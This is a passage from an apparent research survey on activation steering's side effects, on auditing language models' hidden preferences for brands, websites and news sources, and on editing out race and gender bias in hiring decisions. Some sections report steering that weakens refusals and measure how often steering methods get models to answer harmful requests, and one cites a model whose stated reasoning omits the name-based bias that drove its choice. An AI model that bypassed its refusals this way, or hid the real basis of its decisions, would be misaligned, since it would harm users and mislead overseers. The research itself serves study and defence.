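The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors only weakly predicts how much steering one will strengthen or weaken the other. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held back from the fitting. Which measure was best depended on the model, so choosing one requires the matrix of side effects it is supposed to predict. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't account for side effects that differ by direction, as they often do. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18 to 26% do so with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

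Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Some researchers have tried to screen for this by checking how similar a steering vector is to the model's refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals, so low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

Their own forecast uses different vectors for the steered behaviour and the measured one. The steered behaviour has its steering vector v, and the measured behaviour has a probe r, which predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers later. A matrix W estimates how a change at the first layer will look by the time it reaches the second. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

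(W vᵢ)·rⱼ

Steering A can raise B even when steering B lowers A. For example, if W leaves every vector unchanged, behaviour A could have the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), while behaviour B has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering A then changes B by (1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5, and steering B changes A by (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so a similarity check would miss both effects.

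The researchers fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The simple similarity check was right in 66 to 75% of cases, and the forecast's lead over it could be due to chance. The forecast ranked whole sets of side effects better than the similarity check in five of six comparisons. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

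The forecast missed most of the large side effects. The tenth of side effects that it flagged included only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth. How easily a behaviour changes under steering in general was a better guide to size, but measuring this requires other steering experiments. An operator could use the forecast to decide which tests to run first, but would still need to run them.

### Which behaviours change most

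Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used 18 existing datasets to study side effects on behaviours related to safety. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, to show less bias or to hallucinate less (make fewer claims that are unsupported or contradict the source). For each intervention, they summarised the changes in everything they hadn't meant to change:

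entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

If steering doesn't change three scores and moves a fourth by 20 points, the root-mean-square change is √(400/4) = 10 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and prevents increases and decreases from canceling out.

Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points on this measure. Social behaviours and judgements about morality and politics changed the most, by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. An operator who tested only the edited model's reasoning would miss these changes.

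One of the social behaviours is brand bias, a tendency to favour particular products in recommendations. An edit that stops a shopping assistant from suggesting one kind of item could therefore also change which permitted products the assistant favours. An audit done before the edit wouldn't reveal the new preference.

The same intervention can also have opposite effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political leaning to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, so it is risky to approve an edit for one model based on tests on another.

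Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit side effects. The first was to reject any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled. The second was to steer only when a condition held, as in Lee and colleagues' method for selective refusal. This reduced side effects for refusal and hallucination without making steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were so similar to the harmless prompts that the condition triggered when it shouldn't have.

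The side effects may arise because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Moving an activation along one direction would then disturb several features at once. Siu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis but don't test it.

### How strongly a model can be steered

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also does more damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing the strength of contrastive activation addition, which is steering with a difference of averages. Raj applied the procedure to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering towards and away from each behaviour, for a total of 56 combinations.

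The first step is to choose the layer at which steering changes the behaviour most. The next is to try several strengths at that layer and measure how each affects accuracy on three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. A strength is acceptable only if

lower bound of the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

on all three benchmarks. Here ε is the largest loss that the operator will accept, and the lower bound is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval. If accuracy falls by half a point, with an interval from −2 to +1, the strength passes at a limit of 3 points but fails at a limit of 1. Of the acceptable strengths, Raj picks the one that changes the behaviour most, and chooses zero if none helps.

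Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them again. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and met the accuracy limit.

| Accepted loss | Combinations with some steering | Passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, the behaviour still changed as intended in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the accuracy test. Some of the settings that failed it may have done no real damage, because a loss of 1 point is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per benchmark. The effect on behaviour held up much better, with steering shifting the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on new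 ones. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

Steering that passed the three benchmarks could still harm other abilities. With the settings for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose by 6.63%. Stronger steering generally did more damage.

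This drop in mathematics seems to conflict with Siu and colleagues' finding that reasoning barely changes. The tests probably explain part of the difference. Siu and colleagues tested reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions, whereas GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution, in which one wrong step can spoil the answer. The studies also used different steering methods and different ways of limiting side effects. For an assistant, adding up the prices in a basket of groceries is more like GSM8K than a multiple-choice test.

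Steering also had less predictable effects on free text than on multiple-choice answers. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4, with no information about how Raj had steered the models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the user | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
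| Refusing | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucinating | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or reduce agreement. It reduced refusal but couldn't increase it, and it made hallucination worse whichever way Raj steered. The table leaves out 12 of the 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each never ended. The filter-head experiments scored only first tokens, so they couldn't have detected problems of this kind.

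### Less damaging ways to steer

*Angular Steering* rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, so their length stays the same. It rotates the inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. In tests on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adaptive version rotated activations to angles ten degrees apart around a full circle. Benchmark scores mostly stayed steady, except on Qwen2.5-3B, where they dropped over about a third of the circle. Some of that model's answers to mathematics problems were correct but in the wrong format. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the tests could have missed losses of a few points.

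A method can also preserve a model's abilities because it doesn't change the model much. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by how often they got models to answer harmful requests. In Gemma-2-9B, Angular Steering kept benchmark scores intact but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding a vector succeeded 30 to 40% of the time and reduced performance by 10 to 20%. Comparing damage is therefore fairer at settings where the methods work equally well.

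Nguyen and colleagues' own method looks for the least disruptive change that still moves an activation far enough towards the target. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an activation changes the unrelated feature by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead moves the activation just as far towards the target and leaves the other feature unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. It is a larger change overall, however, and might disturb a third feature. The method balances these effects by minimising

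damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ records which directions vary most, and vary together, in ordinary text. It also keeps the activation's length the same.

At equal success rates, this method was up to 20 points more accurate on benchmarks than adding a vector. But it did hardly better than rotating the activation towards the target. In all four models, the two methods differed by less than half a point in average accuracy and by about 2 points or less in average success. Most of the advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed rather than from choosing the direction more carefully.

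Nguyen and colleagues also found that benchmark accuracy fell as the calculated damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. These correlations support the formula less strongly than they appear to, because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger steering would increase the calculated damage and reduce accuracy even if the formula weighted the directions badly.

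### When steering has the opposite effect

Steering can have the intended effect on average and still move the model the wrong way on some prompts. If a vector raises the logit of the intended answer relative to the other answer by 2 on two prompts and lowers it by 1 on a third, the average effect is +1. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering in two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personality. For several behaviours, steering moved the model the wrong way on nearly half of the questions.

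Part of the reason was that the vectors responded to the question format. Some worked better when the intended answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, and "Yes" and "No" showed a similar difference. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples used to build the vectors, so balancing doesn't solve the problem. A content-rule vector might likewise depend on an item's position in a list or the list's layout.

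The vectors usually still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, but less well. They carried over best when the model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is a problem for enforcing rules, because an operator needs a rule most when a user is pushing the model away from its usual behaviour.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 of these datasets. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. This makes the unwanted answer more likely, which under a content rule would be the banned item. It doesn't always change the model's answer, because the intended one may still be much more likely.

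The researchers also built vectors from seven kinds of prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions (their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), but no prompt type was clearly best. The behaviour being steered mattered more than the prompt type. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples differed in roughly the same direction. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), their average, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't match either of them well. Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups along the steering vector.

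An operator could run the same check before relying on an edit. For filter heads, the operator would compare the queries from many prompts that state the same rule in different words. Sen Sharma and colleagues' causality scores are also averages, so an operator would need to know what the failed runs have in common and whether any of them made a banned item more likely.

### Whether editing a head would do less damage

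Most of the methods in these studies add directions to the residual stream. A few remove a direction, and *Angular Steering* rotates the inputs to whole blocks. All of these methods alter activations that many components receive, and none of them patches queries. Nobody appears to have published a comparable matrix of side effects for filter heads, so we can only infer how these results apply to them.

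There are reasons to expect fewer side effects from a query edit. A new query changes only where a head reads, so the direct change in the head's output is

Σᵢ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) W_O vᵢ

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the attention weights on token i before and after the edit, vᵢ is the token's value, and W_O is the head's output matrix. If the attention weights stay the same, so does the output. This could happen on text that has nothing to do with the rule. Suppose an operator subtracts a "nuts" query, and this lowers every match score by 3 because no token is nuttier than another. The scores (2, 1, 0) become (−1, −2, −3), and softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 both before and after. A steering vector, by contrast, changes the residual stream by the same amount on every text unless a condition turns it off. A query edit also leaves the head's output as a weighted average of what the tokens offer,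 whereas a strong steering vector can push activations well outside their normal range.

After Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of 50 retrieval heads, the model could still recall facts and do arithmetic, which suggests that changing many queries doesn't necessarily damage all of a model's abilities. But this check is coarse, because it didn't cover the behaviours that steering disturbs most, such as agreement with the user and brand bias.

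There are also reasons to expect a query edit to affect more than its target. The main filter-head experiment patched 79 heads across many layers, and every later component can read what those heads write. Real keys are also never perfectly uniform, so a query against nuts might match the keys for seeds, allergies or hardware bolts and shift attention even in a text without nuts. Other heads may compensate for the edit through self-repair, so the operator might have to edit more heads or make a stronger change.

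In Sen Sharma and colleagues' examples, the filter heads also attended to false statements and to complaints in product reviews when the model was asked about them. An edit meant to keep nuts out of a shopping list could therefore interfere with checking facts or summarising reviews. Replacing the whole query is more likely to cause such interference than changing a small part of it, because the query may also hold instructions about the task.

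Researchers could settle the question by enforcing the same rule with a query edit and, separately, with a steering vector, each set to a strength that excludes the same number of banned items. They could then score both models on a broad list of behaviours like Ong and colleagues'. Many of the prompts would need to be unrelated to the rule, because a query edit should have its clearest advantage on those.

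## Behavioural audits of what models choose and pass over

An auditor can look for a hidden preference without access to the model's weights by giving the model many choices and recording what it picks. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated one, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. "Preference" here means only that the model's choices lean one way for reasons other than how well the options meet the request, and implies nothing about wants or feelings.

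### Turning choices into a score

The simplest audit counts how often a model recommends each brand. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek named their top brand in 71.2%, 75.9% and 70.3% of responses, averaged over all product categories. But a model may recommend a brand often because it is the best one. To rule this out, an auditor needs options that are equally good.

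Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used online services that a model can call on, such as five weather services that can all answer the same query. They had ten groups of five services, with 100 queries for each group. A model with no preference would use each service a fifth of the time, so they measured bias as the distance from equal shares:

bias = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to service i, and K is the number of services. If one service gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½(0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to change to make the shares equal. The seven models in the study had average biases between 0.25 and 0.37.

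Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, often the top. Blankenstein and colleagues ran every query five times and rotated the list by one place each time, so that each service appeared once in every position. This let them measure position bias separately from bias towards particular services. In DeepSeek-V3.2, position bias (0.504) was about twice as large as service bias (0.249).

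Real search results are rarely interchangeable, so Song, Park and colleagues (2026) matched them in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. Each model searched the live web, saw up to ten results at a time, and selected as many as it judged suitable. Another language model, which couldn't see the URLs or site names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then paired results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They also showed each list in every rotation to compare paired results in the same position.

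In each comparison, one item wins if the model selects it and not the other, and selecting both or neither counts as a tie. An average of these outcomes would be misleading, because a website that mostly met unpopular rivals would look popular. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that rates competitors by their wins and losses while allowing for the strength of their opponents. It gives each website a rating β. The chances that website s beats website t, loses to it or ties with it are in proportion to

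e^(βₛ), e^(βₜ) and ν·e^((βₛ + βₜ)/2)

where ν determines how common ties are. A website's preference score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing against an average website, which has a rating of 0. If e^β is 1.5 and ν is 2, the three numbers are 1.5, 1 and 2.45. The website then wins 30% of the time and loses 20%, for a score of +10 percentage points.

A single rating per website is a simplification. The correlation between fitted and actual results for pairs of websites was between 0.54 and 0.76, so some websites do better or worse against particular others than their ratings predict.

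### Which websites the models favour

Song and colleagues looked most closely at the four most common websites in each domain, which gives 144 combinations of model and website. In 110 of these, the model had a statistically significant preference for or against the website. The median score was +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for disfavoured ones. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

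Preferences are easier to detect for the most common websites because they supply the most data. Among all websites with enough comparisons to rate, about 85% of the combinations were neutral, meaning the evidence didn't show a preference either way.

A preference that only broke ties might do users little harm, so the researchers tested whether the preference could outweigh quality. They paired items that met the same requirements, except that one item in each pair met an additional requirement. They then counted the cases in which the model selected only one of the two. The table gives the median across models and domains.

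| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The 19% for neutral pairs is the baseline. It includes the models' mistakes, the judge's mistakes, and cases in which the "worse" item was better in some way that the requirements didn't cover. (The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.)

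The 68% probably overstates the effect of the website's name. The matching covers only what the user asked for, and the dispreferred websites include Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. A Facebook post about a suitable hotel may meet the same requirements as a booking page but be less useful. The researchers also used the same runs to classify the websites and calculate these rates, so an item that a model selected for some other reason could count towards both.

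### Changing only the label

To isolate the effect of a website's name, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same lists with the URLs removed and the site names masked. Restoring the URLs and names raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred websites by 5.9. In nine of the models, restoring the URL alone produced more than 80% of the change. Any preference that remained while the names were hidden must have another cause, such as how a site writes its listings.

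They also tested matched pairs of items, one from a preferred website and one from a dispreferred website. They showed each pair with the correct URLs and with the URLs swapped, in both orders each time, so a model that ignored the URLs would choose each one half the time. In shopping, the models chose the item with the preferred website's URL 19 to 65 percentage points more often than the other. The difference was 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 2.5 to 24 points for accommodation, where three of the 12 results could be due to chance.

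This is strong evidence that the label itself affects the choice. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary search, however, because models could select both items instead of having to choose exactly one of the two, as they did here.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar effect with news. They collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story, and asked models to pick which article they would publish based on journalistic standards. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles they picked. An auditor who saw only the original choices might have attributed the skew to the content of the right-leaning articles, when it came largely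 from the outlets' names.

A preference can also depend on how the prompt identifies a source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it used the outlet's X handle.

### How a preference can arise

A model can learn to prefer a source even if its developers reward only quality. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer and less likely to give a rejected one. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, such as Kelto or Varnis. The correct answer was always the product that met one more requirement than the other, whichever shop it came from. The researchers varied only how often one shop, the target, supplied the better product. They then tested the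 models on pairs of equally good products.

| Training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | Target shop chosen in the test |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 49.4 to 51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1 to 75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5 to 28.5% |

The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for judging quality. Commercial training could have the same effect, since some websites do have better listings. Among the 20 most common websites in each domain, those whose items met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. But these correlations don't establish how existing models acquired their preferences.

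Repeated exposure to a name can also contribute to a model's preference for it. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about a single service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, below an equal share of 20%. Frequency alone doesn't explain the preferences for news outlets. Khan and colleagues searched ten public training datasets for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

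In Khan and colleagues' tests, larger models generally preferred some sources over others more strongly, perhaps because they had learned more about the sources' reputations. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger Qwen3 models, but their measure for this comparison included bias towards positions as well as services.

### Asking a model what it prefers

Asking a model which sources it prefers is much easier than having it make thousands of choices. Khan and colleagues compared the two approaches in 12 models from six developers. In the direct test, a model ranked two sources by name. In the indirect test, it chose between two items with the same content, each labelled with a different source. For each source, the researchers calculated the share of comparisons it won.

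The agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source. Stated preferences were also usually stronger than those shown in choices. The table gives the standard deviation of the winning shares across 70 online shops, in percentage points.

| Model | When asked directly | When choosing a product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 27.9 | 18.3 |
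| GPT-4.1-Nano | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.8 | 0.4 |

A model that always followed one strict ranking would score about 29, and a model whose choices didn't depend on the shop would score 0. Ministral-8B therefore ranks the shops very consistently when asked, but hardly uses this ranking when it chooses a product.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible can overstate the preference it shows in its behaviour, or even reverse it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts and measured how adding sources changed the probability of each answer. They invented the sources so that the models couldn't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper or agency. In 139 of 195 cases, asking the model directly gave a stronger preference in the same direction as its behaviour. In 38 cases, about one in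 five, it gave the opposite preference.

Preferences also change with context. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision, which is sensible. Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. An audit that used only groceries would have found no preference for Best Buy.

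If a model must choose, indifference may look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore lets models answer that two options are equal or that the choice depends on something else, and leaves these answers out of the ranking. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their test, and 11 of the 13 models still ranked the types of source in the same overall order. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes models carry out the tasks they choose, so that the choice has consequences.

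### Reducing a preference

In Song and colleagues' study, one model had to choose between children's clothes on eBay and Walmart for a user who wanted to pay less than $50. Neither listing gave a price. The model chose Walmart and wrote in its reasoning that Walmart's prices were more likely to be under $50. A preference can therefore appear in a model's reasoning even if the user sees only the final selection.

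The example suggested that models fill in missing information with assumptions about the shop. The researchers tested this on pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from a dispreferred shop. They tried adding the same price to both listings, telling the model that the URL was unrelated to the price, and telling it that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's item.

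| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the URL is unrelated to price | Told the other shop is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, but some much more than others. Telling the model to disregard the URL did almost nothing. Khan and colleagues had a similar result when they told models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news outlets, and the instruction sometimes made the skew worse. Telling the model that the other shop was cheap worked better, but an operator would have to know which shop the model disfavours, and the statement might be false.

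These rates don't measure the effect of the label alone, because each item kept its own text and source. In the label-swapping experiment, which balanced the text, Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred shopping label 72% of the time.

Instructions can work well when they give the model something definite to look for. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

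Retraining corrected a known preference more fully. Before retraining, the three small models that Song and colleagues tested chose Amazon over another shop 54 to 63% of the time when the two products were equally good. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product in half the cases, that fell to 50 to 52%.

Schuster and colleagues used training to counter a different influence, repetition. When they showed the models a claim from one social media account twice, all 13 favoured it over a conflicting claim from a government source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preference.

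In Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy, a small model lists the services that can do the job, and a program picks one of them at random, so nobody needs to know what the model prefers. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the average of service and position bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, fewer than 1% of the services on the small model's lists were unsuitable, but the lists left out 11% of the suitable ones. A random choice makes sense only if the listed services are interchangeable, because it ignores any differences in quality that the first step doesn't check.

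### What an audit of choices can miss

Auditors can find only the preferences that their tests can reveal. A comparison of hotel websites, for example, would not show whether models favour their own developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models respond more favourably to news about their own developers than to news about other companies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment, xAI's models scored 0.15.

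*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) broadens the search with randomised experiments in a mock online shop. Random variation can show which features cause a model to choose a product, but someone still has to decide which features to vary. Tests on products might miss bias in hiring decisions, or a behaviour planted to appear only in rare circumstances.

The prompts also need to resemble real use. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied brand preferences across 102 models using short questions with no personal context. It warns that such measures can fail to predict how models behave in realistic use.

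A model's choices don't show which of its components is responsible for a preference. In Song and colleagues' searches, the user's request came before the results. Filter heads have little influence in that order, so they may play only a small role in source preferences. Activation patching could test this on the prompts with swapped labels, since the two versions of each prompt differ only in their URLs.

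## Audits that use the model's internals

Filter heads seem a promising place to look for the source of a hidden preference, because their queries encode the test the model uses to select items. But in every published experiment on them, the prompt stated that test, so none has shown that filter heads would encode a preference nobody stated.

### Where an unstated preference could sit

The possibilities below come from reasoning about how attention works, not from experiments.

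Suppose a user asks for fruit and the list includes two equally good apples, one from brand A and one from brand B. In a toy attention head whose coordinates stand for "fruit" and "brand A", the apples have the keys (2, 1) and (2, 0). The query (2, 0) gives both a match score of 4, so they get equal attention.

A hidden preference for brand A could change the query to (2, 1). The first apple then scores 5 and the second 4. If these are the only two items, dividing the scores by √2 and applying softmax gives the first apple 0.67 of the attention and the second 0.33.

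The preference could also be in the keys. Training might have led the model to represent brand A's apple as a better example of a fruit, with the key (2.5, 1). The untilted query (2, 0) would then also give it a score of 5, and the attention would again be 0.67 to 0.33, so an attention plot would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor could remove the brand coordinate from the query, which would end the preference if it was in the query and change nothing if it was in the keys.

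A third possibility is that the model sets a match flag, marking brand A's apple as a good choice while reading it. The filter heads might then show nothing unusual. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved a flag from one item to another, they cleared it from the other items by replacing those items' representations with ones from prompts that asked for something the items didn't match. That would remove a mark that depends on the request, but if the model marks brand A's products as good whatever the request, the replacement would contain the mark too. A better replacement would come from the same prompt with brand A's name changed to brand B's.

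Finally, the heads could attend to both apples equally but copy more from one of them, or a later layer could raise the logit of brand A's apple. The auditor would then see equal attention to both apples even though the model chose one more often.

| Where the preference acts | Attention of the filter heads | Change that should remove the preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Leans towards brand A | Take the brand direction out of the query |
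| Keys | Leans towards brand A | Give brand A's apple the key of its rival |
| Match flag | May look even | Replace the apple's representation with one made under brand B's name |
| Values or later layers | Even | Change what the heads copy, or edit the later component |

Some tasks, such as saying whether a list contains a certain kind of item, may hardly involve filter heads. A hiring tool that answers "yes" or "no" to one résumé at a time may have more in common with that task than with picking an item from a list.

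### How a filter-head audit could run

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind. An auditor could begin with lists on which several items fit the request equally well, and compare the items that the heads attend to with those that the stated rule picks out. If the attention goes mostly to one of several suitable items, something besides the stated rule is affecting the heads. For two items A and B, the attention weights a_A and a_B in one head satisfy

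ln(a_A/a_B) = q·(k_A − k_B)/√d

In the toy example, this is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so brand A's apple gets about twice as much attention as its rival. The auditor would average this number over many lists, rotating the positions and swapping the brand names between items. If the brand doesn't affect where the head attends, the average for items with brand A's name should be close to zero.

The auditor could also adapt the training-free probe. For each suspected criterion, the auditor would write a prompt such as "find the product made by brand A", save the query, and score the items on ordinary lists against that query. If the scores predict which of two equally suitable items the model chooses, the criterion may explain the choice. But the model might instead be selecting by something correlated with the brand, such as price.

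The next step would therefore be to remove from the ordinary query whatever it shares with the brand query and see whether the choices even out. Any two of these queries will share a lot because both ask for an item from a list, so the auditor would first have to subtract the average of the queries for many unrelated criteria. Otherwise, the edit might damage selection in general.

False alarms would be common. A head may attend more to an apple than to a fig because an apple is a more typical fruit, which is not a hidden preference. Testing many criteria also produces false alarms by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 200 criteria and the model selects by only one of them. If the test detects a real preference 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the other criteria, it will on average flag about ten criteria wrongly and 0.8 correctly. More than nine in ten flags would be wrong, so the auditor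 would have to confirm each one on new prompts.

The audit would also miss some preferences. Patching the filter heads redirects selection by nationality only about half the time, so finding no sign of a nationality preference in those heads would be weak evidence that the model had none. The same is true of any preference tested on prompts that put the request before the list.

The most serious limitation is that the auditor has to name the criterion first, as with the training-free probe. If the auditor asked the model to "pick one" without giving a criterion, the query might contain the model's own criterion. But the auditor would still need to compare it with queries for named criteria, and these would not include a preference that nobody had thought of.

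### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The closest tested case concerns a preference that researchers already suspected. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants. They used real information technology résumés and changed only the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the paired versions. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over all four.

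These instructions seemed to work with short prompts, where the gaps between Black and White candidates were about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

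Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Whenever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias remained at a similar size after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's page, so those phrases don't appear to be the main cause.

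The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns. It accepted one of these résumés under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected it under "Todd Baker". It listed the unpolished format and a background outside the technology industry as concerns in both cases, but treated them as decisive only for Baker. This fits the definition of a hidden preference well, since the model was prompted not to use it and the model's explanations didn't mention it.

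Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations. They ran each model on a separate set of machine-written decision scenarios and averaged its activations for each group. To get a direction for race, they subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They did the same for gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

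v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint of the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 3 and 1, then b is 2. Activations of 3.4 and 0.9 along u both become 2, so a later component can no longer distinguish them along u. Setting both to 0 would also remove the difference, but 0 may be an unusual value for the model. In early tests, setting the values to 0 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

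The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender at every token and layer. It usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés that signalled race only through a college affiliation. The models had favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names would not have removed this gap. The researchers had built the edit from a dataset without these colleges, yet it still reduced the gap, which suggests that the directions capture more than particular names.

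Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt that generalised less well. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan tried to erase racial bias from two smaller models. They reduced it by about half, and the reduction carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

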